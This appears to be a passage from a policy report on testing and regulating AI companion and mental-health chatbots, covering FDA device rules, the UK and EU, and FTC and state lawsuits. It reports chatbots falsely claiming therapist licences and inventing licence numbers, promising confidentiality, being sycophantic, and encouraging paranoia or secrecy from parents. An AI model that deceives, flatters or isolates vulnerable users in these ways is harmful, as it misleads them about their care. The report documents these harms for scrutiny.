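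Longer tests can reveal problems that single prompts miss. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as one situation where the company's safeguards can fall short. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and testers playing teenagers in crisis talked to ChatGPT for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. That delay explains only some of the failures, because other accounts had been linked for longer.

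Tests of specialised products suggest that human staff matter a great deal. In more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, Common Sense Media found that Wysa failed to recognise signs of psychiatric emergencies. Two school-based apps, Alongside and Sonar, had a trained person on the phone to the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. (Technology companies, including makers of some products it tests, help to fund the institute that did this work, though it says it has full editorial independence.)

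Simulated users are good for finding failures and for comparing two versions of a product on identical messages. They can't show how often real users meet those failures, because testers choose difficult cases. They also can't show what happens to users afterwards, because a simulated teenager doesn't become dependent, stop seeing friends or go to hospital. Even if a chatbot passes every such test, the company still has no evidence that its users are better off, only evidence about the chatbot's replies.

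Judging the replies is also partly a matter of opinion. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Test results go out of date quickly. On OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. An update could also make replies worse, so a company should repeat its tests after each one.

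### Why teenagers need their own evidence

Results from adults may not apply to teenagers. De Freitas argues that adolescents may be especially vulnerable to a companion that acts hurt when they leave, because their social sensitivity develops before their impulse control. Teenagers are also still learning how to handle disagreement and disappointment with friends, so a companion that never disagrees might deprive a 14-year-old of practice, even if it would relieve an adult's loneliness. This is plausible, but no long trial has tested it.

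Some harms are specific to minors. FTC commissioner Mark Meador cited newspaper reports of chatbots from several companies having sexual conversations with underage users (Meador, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*). In the 2026 tests, ChatGPT refused all requests for romantic or sexual role-play from teen accounts, but it still answered as a partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?". Teenagers who register as adults may not get those protections. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Some of the prompts said the user was 13, but ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenage version.

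Researchers can't rely on parents to notice problems, so they need to ask teenagers directly and in private. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that many people aged 12 to 21 seem to seek mental health advice from chatbots without any adult knowing.

An ethical trial with teenagers would normally need a parent's permission and the teenager's own agreement. It would also need a clinician on call, an independent committee that can stop the trial, and a clear explanation of when researchers would break confidentiality. Telling a parent is not always safe. One of Common Sense Media's simulated teenagers had an abusive father, and a real teenager in that situation might need researchers to contact another adult. The trial should start with older teenagers and a product that has already passed tests for sexual content and for how it responds to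 users in crisis. The control group should get something useful, such as contact with a youth worker, and everyone should have access to crisis support. As with adults, a trial that excluded people with suicidal thoughts could not support any claim about them.

### Users with nobody else to turn to

Defenders of emotional-support chatbots argue that critics compare them with a good therapist, although many users would otherwise have no help. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* points to shortages of mental health staff and the rising cost of care. On this view, a chatbot that refers three-quarters of distressed teenagers to help is better than nothing, and shutting it down could lead to deaths. The reports from thirty students that Replika had kept them from attempting suicide are a reason to take the argument seriously.

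It doesn't apply to every user, however. RAND found that young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor were more likely than others to ask chatbots for advice. In interviews for Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026), young people said they turned to chatbots partly to avoid burdening friends, which suggests that they had friends they could have turned to. For these users, the chatbot may add to other support or replace it. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) makes a broader case for access, but its main evidence is that teenagers use ChatGPT for learning and productivity, which has little bearing on emotional support.

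A company that argues its chatbot is better than waiting for therapy should test that claim on people who are waiting. It could recruit adults on therapy waiting lists, give half of them the chatbot, and record serious events, deterioration and contact with other people in both groups. If the chatbot group had fewer crises and still took up therapy when a place became available, the company would have good evidence for its claim.

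## Whether medical-device evaluation applies, and whether it should

Most companion apps and emotional-support chatbots have reached the public without a medical regulator checking that they are safe or that they work. In the United States this is usually legal. The FDA reviews medical devices, and whether a chatbot is one depends mainly on the use its seller intends.

### Intended use

US law defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software can qualify, depending on its intended use, meaning the purpose the seller gives it. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the seller's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all reveal that purpose.

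Two companies could therefore sell the same chatbot under different rules. If one offers it for companionship and the other as a treatment for depression, only the second is selling a medical device.

Whether medical-device evaluation applies to an app depends on the app's design as well as any disclaimer. Suppose an app's website promises only "support", but the app gives every new user the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and starts a course of exercises for anyone who scores 10 or more. The company would struggle to argue that the app is unrelated to depression.

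### Wellness products and enforcement discretion

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), last revised on 6 January, explains how the agency applies this exclusion and a broader policy on low-risk products. The policy covers a product only if its seller intends it solely for general wellness and it poses a low risk to users and others.

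Under the FDA's wellness policy, sellers can make two kinds of claim. They can promise a general improvement in something like relaxation, stress, sleep or self-esteem, without mentioning disease. They can also mention a chronic condition if experts widely accept that healthy habits help with it, but only in cautious terms. In one of the FDA's examples, the seller of an app that records sleep, work and exercise can say that, as part of a healthy lifestyle, it "may help living well with anxiety". The policy doesn't cover a claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

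The guidance mentions neither loneliness nor chatbots, so the seller of a companion app has to infer from the general definition of a device whether the app is one. An app sold only to relieve loneliness probably isn't, because loneliness is not a disease.

The low-risk condition is harder to apply. The FDA's examples of risky products include sunlamps, lasers and implants, all of which can injure the body, whereas a chatbot that worsens a delusion does psychological harm. The FDA also recommends considering whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. A chatbot that leads users through therapy exercises might therefore fail the low-risk condition even if its adverts mention only stress.

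*FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, from the law firm Honigman, argues that the January revision adds some flexibility but is not a wholesale change, although some commentators saw it as deregulation. Much of the new text concerns wearable sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure. The guidance also states that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. A seller can't use wellness status as evidence for a claim, and the advertising rules on substantiation still apply.

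Products under enforcement discretion fall between wellness products and fully regulated devices. They may legally be devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements because the risk is low. One of the FDA's examples is an app that gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises. By contrast, the FDA (2025) classes an app with daily motivational tips for reducing stress as "not a device".

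Here is how four invented claims would probably fare:

| Claim | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone to talk to when you feel alone" | Wellness, or outside device law altogether | Mentions no disease |
| "Breathing exercises to help you manage stress" | Wellness | Stress management is on the FDA's list |
| "A new coping skill every day for people diagnosed with anxiety" | Device under enforcement discretion | Serves patients, but closely matches a low-risk example |
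| "An AI therapist that treats depression" | Device that needs authorisation | Promises to treat a disease |

The coping-skill claim is the least certain. The FDA's example offers a behavioural technique, but a chatbot that spends an hour discussing a patient's fears does much more, so the agency might not extend its discretion that far. Replika's founder described it as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one", which is also hard to classify because it mentions no disease, yet treating disease is a large part of what therapists do.

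### The three routes to market

The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale. For the others, the FDA describes three routes:

- **510(k) notification** is for low- to moderate-risk devices. The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.
- **De Novo classification** is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no such predecessor.
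- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, without relying on a comparison with an earlier product.

The maker of a generative therapy chatbot would probably need the FDA's De Novo route. The existing category of computerised behavioural therapy covers products that patients use alongside their usual care, under a prescriber's supervision, and none of them generates replies. Once the FDA had authorised one such chatbot, competitors could try to show that theirs were equivalent through the cheaper 510(k) route. However, two chatbots with the same purpose can respond very differently to a suicidal user.

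### The committee meeting of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how to evaluate generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, all without AI. Most need a prescription, and each targets a particular condition, such as insomnia.

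The FDA also told the committee that trials of these products typically use sham or active controls, because people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo. Therabot's trial used a waiting list as its control, which would fall short of that.

The FDA asked about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. It then made the case progressively harder by asking about selling the chatbot without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, extending it to several conditions "related to sadness", and offering it to patients aged 21 or younger.

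The committee saw benefits in the prescription version, especially for rural patients. But it was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression, and felt that waiting lists may not be ideal controls, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The approved minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), add that members wanted trials to measure patients' daily functioning as well as their PHQ-9 scores, and wanted testing to start under clinicians' oversight.

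Members considered sale without a prescription much riskier. They thought current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts, and a correct diagnosis requires both. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials run by specialists and were very uncomfortable with any use without a clinician.

Some of this advice would be expensive to follow. The committee suggested that trials might need to show that a chatbot working alone does as well as one with human involvement. Such trials could need hundreds of participants per group.

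Members also wanted to know how often a chatbot misses a safety problem, which an ordinary trial can hardly measure. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot and 20 of them express suicidal intent. Even if it responds properly to all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, also said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, so the advice doesn't directly cover ChatGPT or companion apps that make no medical claim.

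No generative AI product for a mental health condition appears to have gained authorisation since. Moen checked the FDA's list on 29 September 2026 and found no such product among its 1,614 AI-enabled devices (*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, 2026). Moen's company makes its own app, and the same page claims that the FDA had done nothing public since the meeting, overlooking the agency's August discussion paper. The closest recent clearance is Motivista, which the FDA cleared in July 2026 for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not conversational AI.

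### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The committee had asked for a shared scale for rating how independently a product acts and how much its errors matter, and the paper proposes something similar.

One axis is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a range from giving information without directing anyone, through directing an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other axis is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A chatbot that explains what insomnia is would be low on both axes, while one that decides by itself whether a depressed patient needs urgent care would be high on both.

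The framework fits companion AI less well. It is based on the assumption that harm comes from an incorrect output, but a user can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot even if every reply is kind and accurate.

The FDA also suggests testing generative AI for competence, a little like a trainee doctor. Nobody can check every conversation a chatbot might have, whereas ordinary software can be tested on a limited set of inputs. Developers would first benchmark the chatbot with standard tests of its knowledge and safety. They could send it thousands of simulated messages from people in crisis, which would measure the miss rate far more precisely than 20 patients in a trial.

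Clinical confirmation would then test the product in conditions closer to real care. Lenz lists several methods:

- running the product on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", which usually means that the product produces answers during real care but nobody acts on them
- conversations with people playing standardised patients
- having clinicians judge its answers
- studies that follow patients forward in time

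Of these tests, only a study that follows patients can show whether their depression improves, and it needs a control group to show that the chatbot caused the improvement. A company could do well on all the other tests and still have no evidence of benefit.

The most important idea may be that the FDA could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarking and clinicians' reviews of sampled conversations. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring a therapy chatbot can detect worsening replies, but without a comparison group it can't show whether users would have recovered anyway.

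The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't settle which products are devices, which is the main gap for makers of companion AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes this gap and adds that the paper's risk scale does not map clearly onto the three existing device classes. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. On its web page for the paper, the FDA stresses that the document is not guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

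*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent in hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the two axes but wanted refinements. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, and asked the FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device.

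ATA Action, a telemedicine advocacy group, wanted manufacturers to be accountable for their products and called for federal and state authorities to jointly run "sandboxes", supervised settings for trying out new products (Pennic, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026). It also favoured predetermined change control plans, which let a company make updates without a fresh application if it has described them in advance and the FDA has agreed.

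### Treating patients before authorisation

The FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets a few companies treat patients with unauthorised devices. The pilot is tied to a new payment scheme in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists depression and anxiety among the eligible conditions. Patients must be under a clinician's supervision, and the device must not pose a potentially serious risk. Companies collect data on how patients fare, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation later. They can ask the agency not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, and it decides case by case.

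Four companies had joined the FDA's digital device pilot by 21 August 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*). One of them, SonderMind, is developing an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, to be used alongside therapy or medication. Another, Limbic, offers Unpacked, a service in which an AI voice agent phones patients for 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, with clinician oversight (Fierce Healthcare, *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*). The consultancy Innolitics believes Unpacked is the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the US under such a pilot (*Early Lessons on What It Takes*).

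The TEMPO pilot does not help a company that wants to sell a therapy chatbot to the general public. The company still needs authorisation to offer the device outside the Medicare scheme, and selection for the pilot is not a finding that the device works.

### The UK and the EU

British and European law also start from the seller's intended purpose. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on digital mental health products in February 2025. Under that guidance, a product is likely to be a device if it has a medical purpose and does more than simple tasks such as displaying a leaflet on a screen. Much therapy software has fallen into the UK's lowest risk class, in which manufacturers declare their own compliance.

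NICE, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to use, has a separate framework that requires more evidence for products that treat or diagnose than for those that only give information. In 2023, NICE conditionally recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety, to be used with support from a trained practitioner while researchers gathered more evidence. This arrangement resembles TEMPO, but the products were structured courses rather than generative chatbots.

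The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software for treating or alleviating disease, but not software for lifestyle and wellbeing. Products in all but the lowest risk class generally need an assessment by an independent body. Under the EU's AI Act, AI in a device that needs such an assessment counts as high-risk and must meet further requirements, including human oversight.

The AI Act also has rules that apply whether or not a seller makes a medical claim. Companies must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. They may not use manipulative techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. These rules could cover a companion app that falls outside device law, but they do not require evidence that the app improves wellbeing.

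### The case for reviewing companions as devices

At the 2025 meeting Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Many users are vulnerable.
2. Many use the product as therapy, whatever its label.
3. Sellers can avoid review by choosing their words.

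If all three are true, the argument goes, regulators should judge a product by how people use it.

There is good evidence that many users are vulnerable. Replika's own research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with serious problems, and students who turned to AI in distress reported more past suicidal thoughts. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the committee that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, so an app for everyday stress will sometimes have users in an emergency. This vulnerability is a reason for some protection, but not necessarily for medical-device regulation, since casinos and bars also have vulnerable customers and are not regulated that way.

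Therapeutic use is also common. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a "gray area" of products that companies market one way but people use as mental health tools. But people also use running, music and diaries to cope with depression. If use alone made something a device, the FDA would have to review every general assistant for every illness that anyone discussed with it. A workable rule would need a threshold, perhaps that the company knows many of its users are ill and has designed features for them.

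Readers may barely notice the difference between "helps treat an anxiety disorder" and "may help living well with anxiety", but it can determine whether a chatbot is regulated as a medical device. A seller who chooses the milder phrase can no longer promise treatment, but the chatbot is no safer. If it encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, the harm is the same whichever phrase the seller used.

The three premises therefore support checking safety more strongly than they support requiring proof of benefit. A seller that promises only companionship has no treatment effect to prove, but its users may still be in danger. Device review checks both safety and benefit, so applying it to every companion app would require some sellers to provide evidence of a medical benefit they never claimed.

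### The case against

Woebot is the usual example of the cost of review. The company had won breakthrough status from the FDA for its postpartum depression product, but it closed its app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it.

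This is one founder's account, and Woebot also had to compete with general chatbots that could converse much more freely. But the episode does show an incentive to avoid medical claims. A company with a fairly cautious product and a specific medical claim faced years of review, while competitors that avoided such claims faced none. Opponents of regulation conclude that the FDA should require less of companies like Woebot, though one could equally conclude that it should require more of their competitors.

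Authorisation has commercial benefits too. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US government research agency, told the committee that insurers tend to favour prescription apps that the FDA has cleared and do not yet cover stand-alone conversational tools. But Pear Therapeutics went bankrupt in 2023 even though it had three authorised apps.

A more fundamental objection is that the products change rapidly. A three-month trial takes perhaps a year to plan, run and analyse, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Zuckerman, who wants strict review, conceded that evaluating a constantly changing system is nearly impossible, especially for an agency short of staff. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped to develop Therabot, proposed that developers test their systems continuously and that the FDA audit how they do it.

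A company could also keep the tested version on sale until it has checked the new one. Makers of medical products routinely accept that constraint, but here it might mean keeping a model that handles crises worse than its successor. Change control plans would help with small updates, but a completely new model is harder to describe in advance.

Others object that ordinary friendship is not treatment. A good friend may do more for a sad person than any app, yet regulators don't require clinical trials of friendship. This is a good reason not to require proof that companionship cures an illness. It is a weaker reason to leave companion apps alone, because an app, unlike a friend, can talk to millions of people at once and earn money from keeping them online. The FDA has no special expertise in friendship, though, and those differences are matters for consumer protection and product safety.

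The objection about access depends on whether the products work. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, told the committee that unmet need was driving people to generative AI, and that well-designed wellness products could help them at low risk. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, reported that self-guided tools are effective for people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who have no other treatment. But committee member John Torous noted that many of the underlying studies used waiting lists or inactive controls. Each year of delay deprives people of help if the benefits are real, but it does much less harm, and may protect some users, if the benefits are mostly an effect of weak control groups.

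Even some critics of the industry have doubts about authorisation. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants rigorous trials, warned that companies might use FDA authorisation to protect themselves when injured users seek redress.

### Proposals in between

As a compromise, regulators could match the evidence they require to the claim, much as NICE's framework does. A promise of company would need no trial, a promise to reduce loneliness would need a controlled trial with a loneliness questionnaire, and a promise to treat depression would need full device review. This is fair to sellers and easy to explain. But companies could still choose a modest claim to avoid scrutiny, so regulators would have to judge the overall impression of the marketing and the chatbot's own replies.

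That weakness matters less if every product has to pass basic safety tests, whatever its seller claims. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT urged the FDA to require interfaces through which independent researchers could test chatbots with simulated users in crisis. The tests would be far cheaper than a trial and could be repeated after each update. Companies might train their chatbots to pass known tests, so testers would need to keep some test messages secret. The FDA might lack the power to impose such tests on products that aren't devices, in which case Congress or another agency would have to act.

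Clearer labels would cost even less. Wright proposed a public register of cleared mental health products, and Andy Molnar, who works in digital health policy, wanted labels that state a product's purpose, evidence and limits. A register would help doctors and careful buyers, but labels probably do less for people in distress. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts, and Zuckerman doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings.

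Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI makes an app with a counsellor on call, argued that a licensed clinician should back up any AI that offers healthcare support. Some states have gone further and banned AI therapy. Therabot's trial suggests that human backup is valuable, but also that a popular app would need many clinicians. When a committee member asked how to stop companies from hiring too few, Chick replied that the rules should require enough professionals for the number of users. Such a rule would make the service safer, but it would remove much of the cost advantage that lets a chatbot reach people who can't afford a therapist.

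Conditional access, as in TEMPO, gives patients a product early in exchange for data. But those data may lack a control group, as a customer survey does. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the committee that a stepped-wedge trial could help. Clinics would start using the chatbot on dates drawn at random, and researchers would compare patients at clinics that had started with patients at clinics still waiting. Every clinic would eventually get the chatbot, and the FDA would have data from a control group when it decided whether to authorise the product.

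## Enforcement by US consumer-protection authorities

Most companion apps do not undergo medical-device review, so the FTC and state attorneys general are the main US authorities for handling doubtful wellbeing claims. Both have taken a growing interest in chatbots since mid-2025, but their public actions mostly concern promises of safety, chatbots falsely presented as therapists, and harm to children. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought any case over a claim that an AI companion improves wellbeing.

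### What an authority has to prove

An authority can base a case on an unsupported benefit claim, a false claim about safety or professional status, or an unfair design.

To challenge an unsupported benefit claim such as "reduces loneliness", the Federal Trade Commission has to prove that the advert made the claim, that the claim mattered to buyers, and that the seller lacked a reasonable basis for it at the time. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Most of the argument would be between experts, about trials and control groups.

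To act against a false claim of safety or professional status, authorities have to show that the statement was untrue or misleading and that it mattered to consumers. They can check a licence number against a public register in a few minutes. A safety claim is harder to disprove because no product is safe for everyone, so authorities look for internal documents showing that the company knew of a danger and didn't disclose it. They could also argue that a company needs evidence before it calls a product safe, just as it does before it promises a benefit.

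The FTC can challenge a design as unfair even if the company has made no false statement. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Manipulative farewells would be hard to challenge this way, because nobody has yet shown that they do users lasting harm. The company could also defend itself with good evidence that its app helps people, since the FTC has to weigh the benefits.

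An authority can have less to prove under state law. In Florida, a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is also, for example, unethical, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. That test does not expressly require weighing the practice's benefits.

### The FTC's study of seven companies

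On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced orders to seven companies under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies (maker of Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how companion bots may affect children's mental health.

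The companies had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The law firm summary Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025) lists what the FTC wanted to know, including how each company:

- tests and monitors its chatbot for negative effects, before and after launch
- reduces those effects, especially on children
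- develops and approves characters
- makes money from users' engagement
- uses disclosures and advertising

The questions about testing concern harm. A company could answer them fully without having any evidence that its chatbot makes people less lonely.

Meador wrote that the study did not serve a specific law-enforcement purpose, though he wanted the FTC to act if later inquiries found that companies had broken the law. The agency was still gathering information in March 2026. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), who heads the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, described the study as an effort to understand how companies evaluate their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. No findings appear to be public yet. The FTC set no completion date when it began the study, according to Lennett in *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact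 on children*. Such studies can take years. The FTC's study of social media companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024.

### The nearest FTC cases

The FTC has brought cases over other AI claims, and two of them suggest how it might treat a wellbeing claim. In one, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not advertise without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The FTC could use similar reasoning against a company that sells an "AI therapist" without comparing it with a human therapist.

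Workado, the second company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing in the company's own tests. Mufarrige explained that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic text, while Workado sold the tool for general use. A companion-AI company would run a similar risk if it tested its app on psychology students and advertised the result to lonely retirees.

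The current FTC seems less inclined to bring cases over what a product might do. In December 2025 it set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could generate fake customer reviews. Mufarrige said that condemning a technology merely because someone could misuse it is inconsistent with the law, and that the original complaint had ignored AI's benefits. An advertising case fits this approach better than a case about emotional dependence because it is based on the company's own claims.

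The agency has since become more aggressive towards AI companies, though mainly over security. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, focus on security incidents and safeguards but also ask for marketing materials, so the FTC may obtain records of what the companies promised and what they knew. It has not accused either company of anything.

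### Chatbots that claim to be licensed therapists

On 10 June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups sent a complaint to the FTC and to every state's attorney general and mental health licensing boards about Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, which both let users create characters. The groups had tested the most popular therapy character on each platform.

Character.AI's "Therapist", with more than 46 million interactions, said it was a licensed counsellor. When asked for its licence number, it replied that professional ethics prevented it from giving one. Meta's character claimed licences in Washington, DC, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other places. The link it offered for checking them led nowhere.

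The groups' most telling test used a character they had created and labelled as unlicensed in its description. The character still told a user that it held a North Carolina licence and gave a number. Consumer Federation of America found nobody with that number in the state's register of social workers.

A company might argue in its defence that its users wrote these characters, and that it is therefore protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. In this case, though, the user had written the opposite of what the chatbot said. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230 should not apply because the company's own model produced the claim. This argument is strong, but courts have not settled how far Section 230 covers generated text.

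Both characters also promised confidentiality, and Meta's said that the law protected the conversation. However, both companies' privacy policies let them use chats for purposes such as marketing and product development. Character.AI warned that the character was not a real person or a licensed professional, but the warning was in smaller type than the words "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" and disappeared after the first few messages. After the testers stopped chatting, they received emails promoting ten therapist characters.

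This handful of conversations can't show how often the chatbots gave false answers. The groups also asked ChatGPT similar questions, and its answers included no claim to hold a licence, which suggests the other chatbots' false claims were avoidable.

Two months later, in August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation of the same two products. He said the companies might be misleadingly marketing them as mental health tools, and that chatbots posing as sources of emotional support could lead vulnerable people to think they were getting real mental health care. He also questioned the promises of confidentiality. This is probably the closest any state has come to challenging a wellbeing claim, since a company that markets a mental health tool needs evidence that it works. Meta replied that it labels its AIs and tells people the AIs are not licensed professionals. Character.AI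 said every chat has a disclaimer, with an extra one for characters with names like "therapist". No outcome appears to be public.

Pennsylvania took a different legal route in May 2026, when it brought an action against Character.AI over the unlicensed practice of medicine. Licensing laws forbid people without a licence to practise a profession or present themselves as qualified to do so. The state does not need to show that the advice was bad, and Character.AI could not defend itself by showing that it was good. Whether software can "practise" a profession is harder to settle. Character.AI usually responds to such charges by saying that its characters are fictional and that its disclaimers make this clear. The case does not appear to have produced a final ruling.

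### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer-protection law. It alleges that the company presented its chatbots as harmless entertainment while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement to self-harm. The suit challenges both the company's safety claims and the design of its product. Character.AI has pointed to its safety features and to its decision in late 2025 to bar under-18s from open-ended chats. That change may protect teenagers now, but it doesn't show that the company's earlier statements were true when it made them.

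Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI was at first partly redacted, and an unredacted version became public in October 2026. Internal records that companies ask courts to keep secret are often the best evidence of what those companies knew. No court appears to have decided whether Kentucky's allegations are true. Character.AI's bankruptcy could make any penalty hard to collect, but a state can usually continue a case to enforce its laws against a bankrupt company.

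### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. It objects to statements that safety is "core to our mission" and that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default, and to adverts that present ChatGPT as reliable for almost any task without mentioning that it makes mistakes. The marketing it describes comes closest to wellbeing claims in posts that promote ChatGPT for managing one's healthcare and adverts that show it creating "self-care plans", but Florida does not address whether those plans made anyone feel better.

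The Florida Attorney General argues that OpenAI knew better, alleging that it tested GPT-4o for one week instead of several months to launch a day before a competitor, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has admitted that an update made GPT-4o's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Any company that also promised emotional support would have difficulty reconciling that promise with such an admission.

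Florida's allegations of unfair design include a failure to warn of dangers, a lack of age checks and parental consent, and features that promote compulsive use. The state also criticises ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default and which the state says helps simulate a personal connection. Memory is a selling point for most companion apps, so a ruling against it could affect companies across the industry.

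OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into ChatGPT, including a more protective version, age estimation, and parental controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. In September Florida asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case continues.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia while pretending to be compassionate (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends the same things.

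OpenAI answered that it has protections for teenagers and that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for purposes such as learning and productivity.

Arkansas alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers although it knew of serious risks. The state wants $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each misled user as a violation, the penalty for 1,000 users would be $10 million. The FTC has weaker powers for a first offence. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, it can't go straight to federal court to seek refunds for an ordinary deceptive advert and generally has to follow a longer procedure.

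Texas filed its own suit on 23 October, separate from its 2025 investigation. One of its allegations is that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" to win users' trust and keep them engaged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). If a court found this deceptive, companion-app claims such as "The AI companion who cares" would be much harder to defend as puffery.

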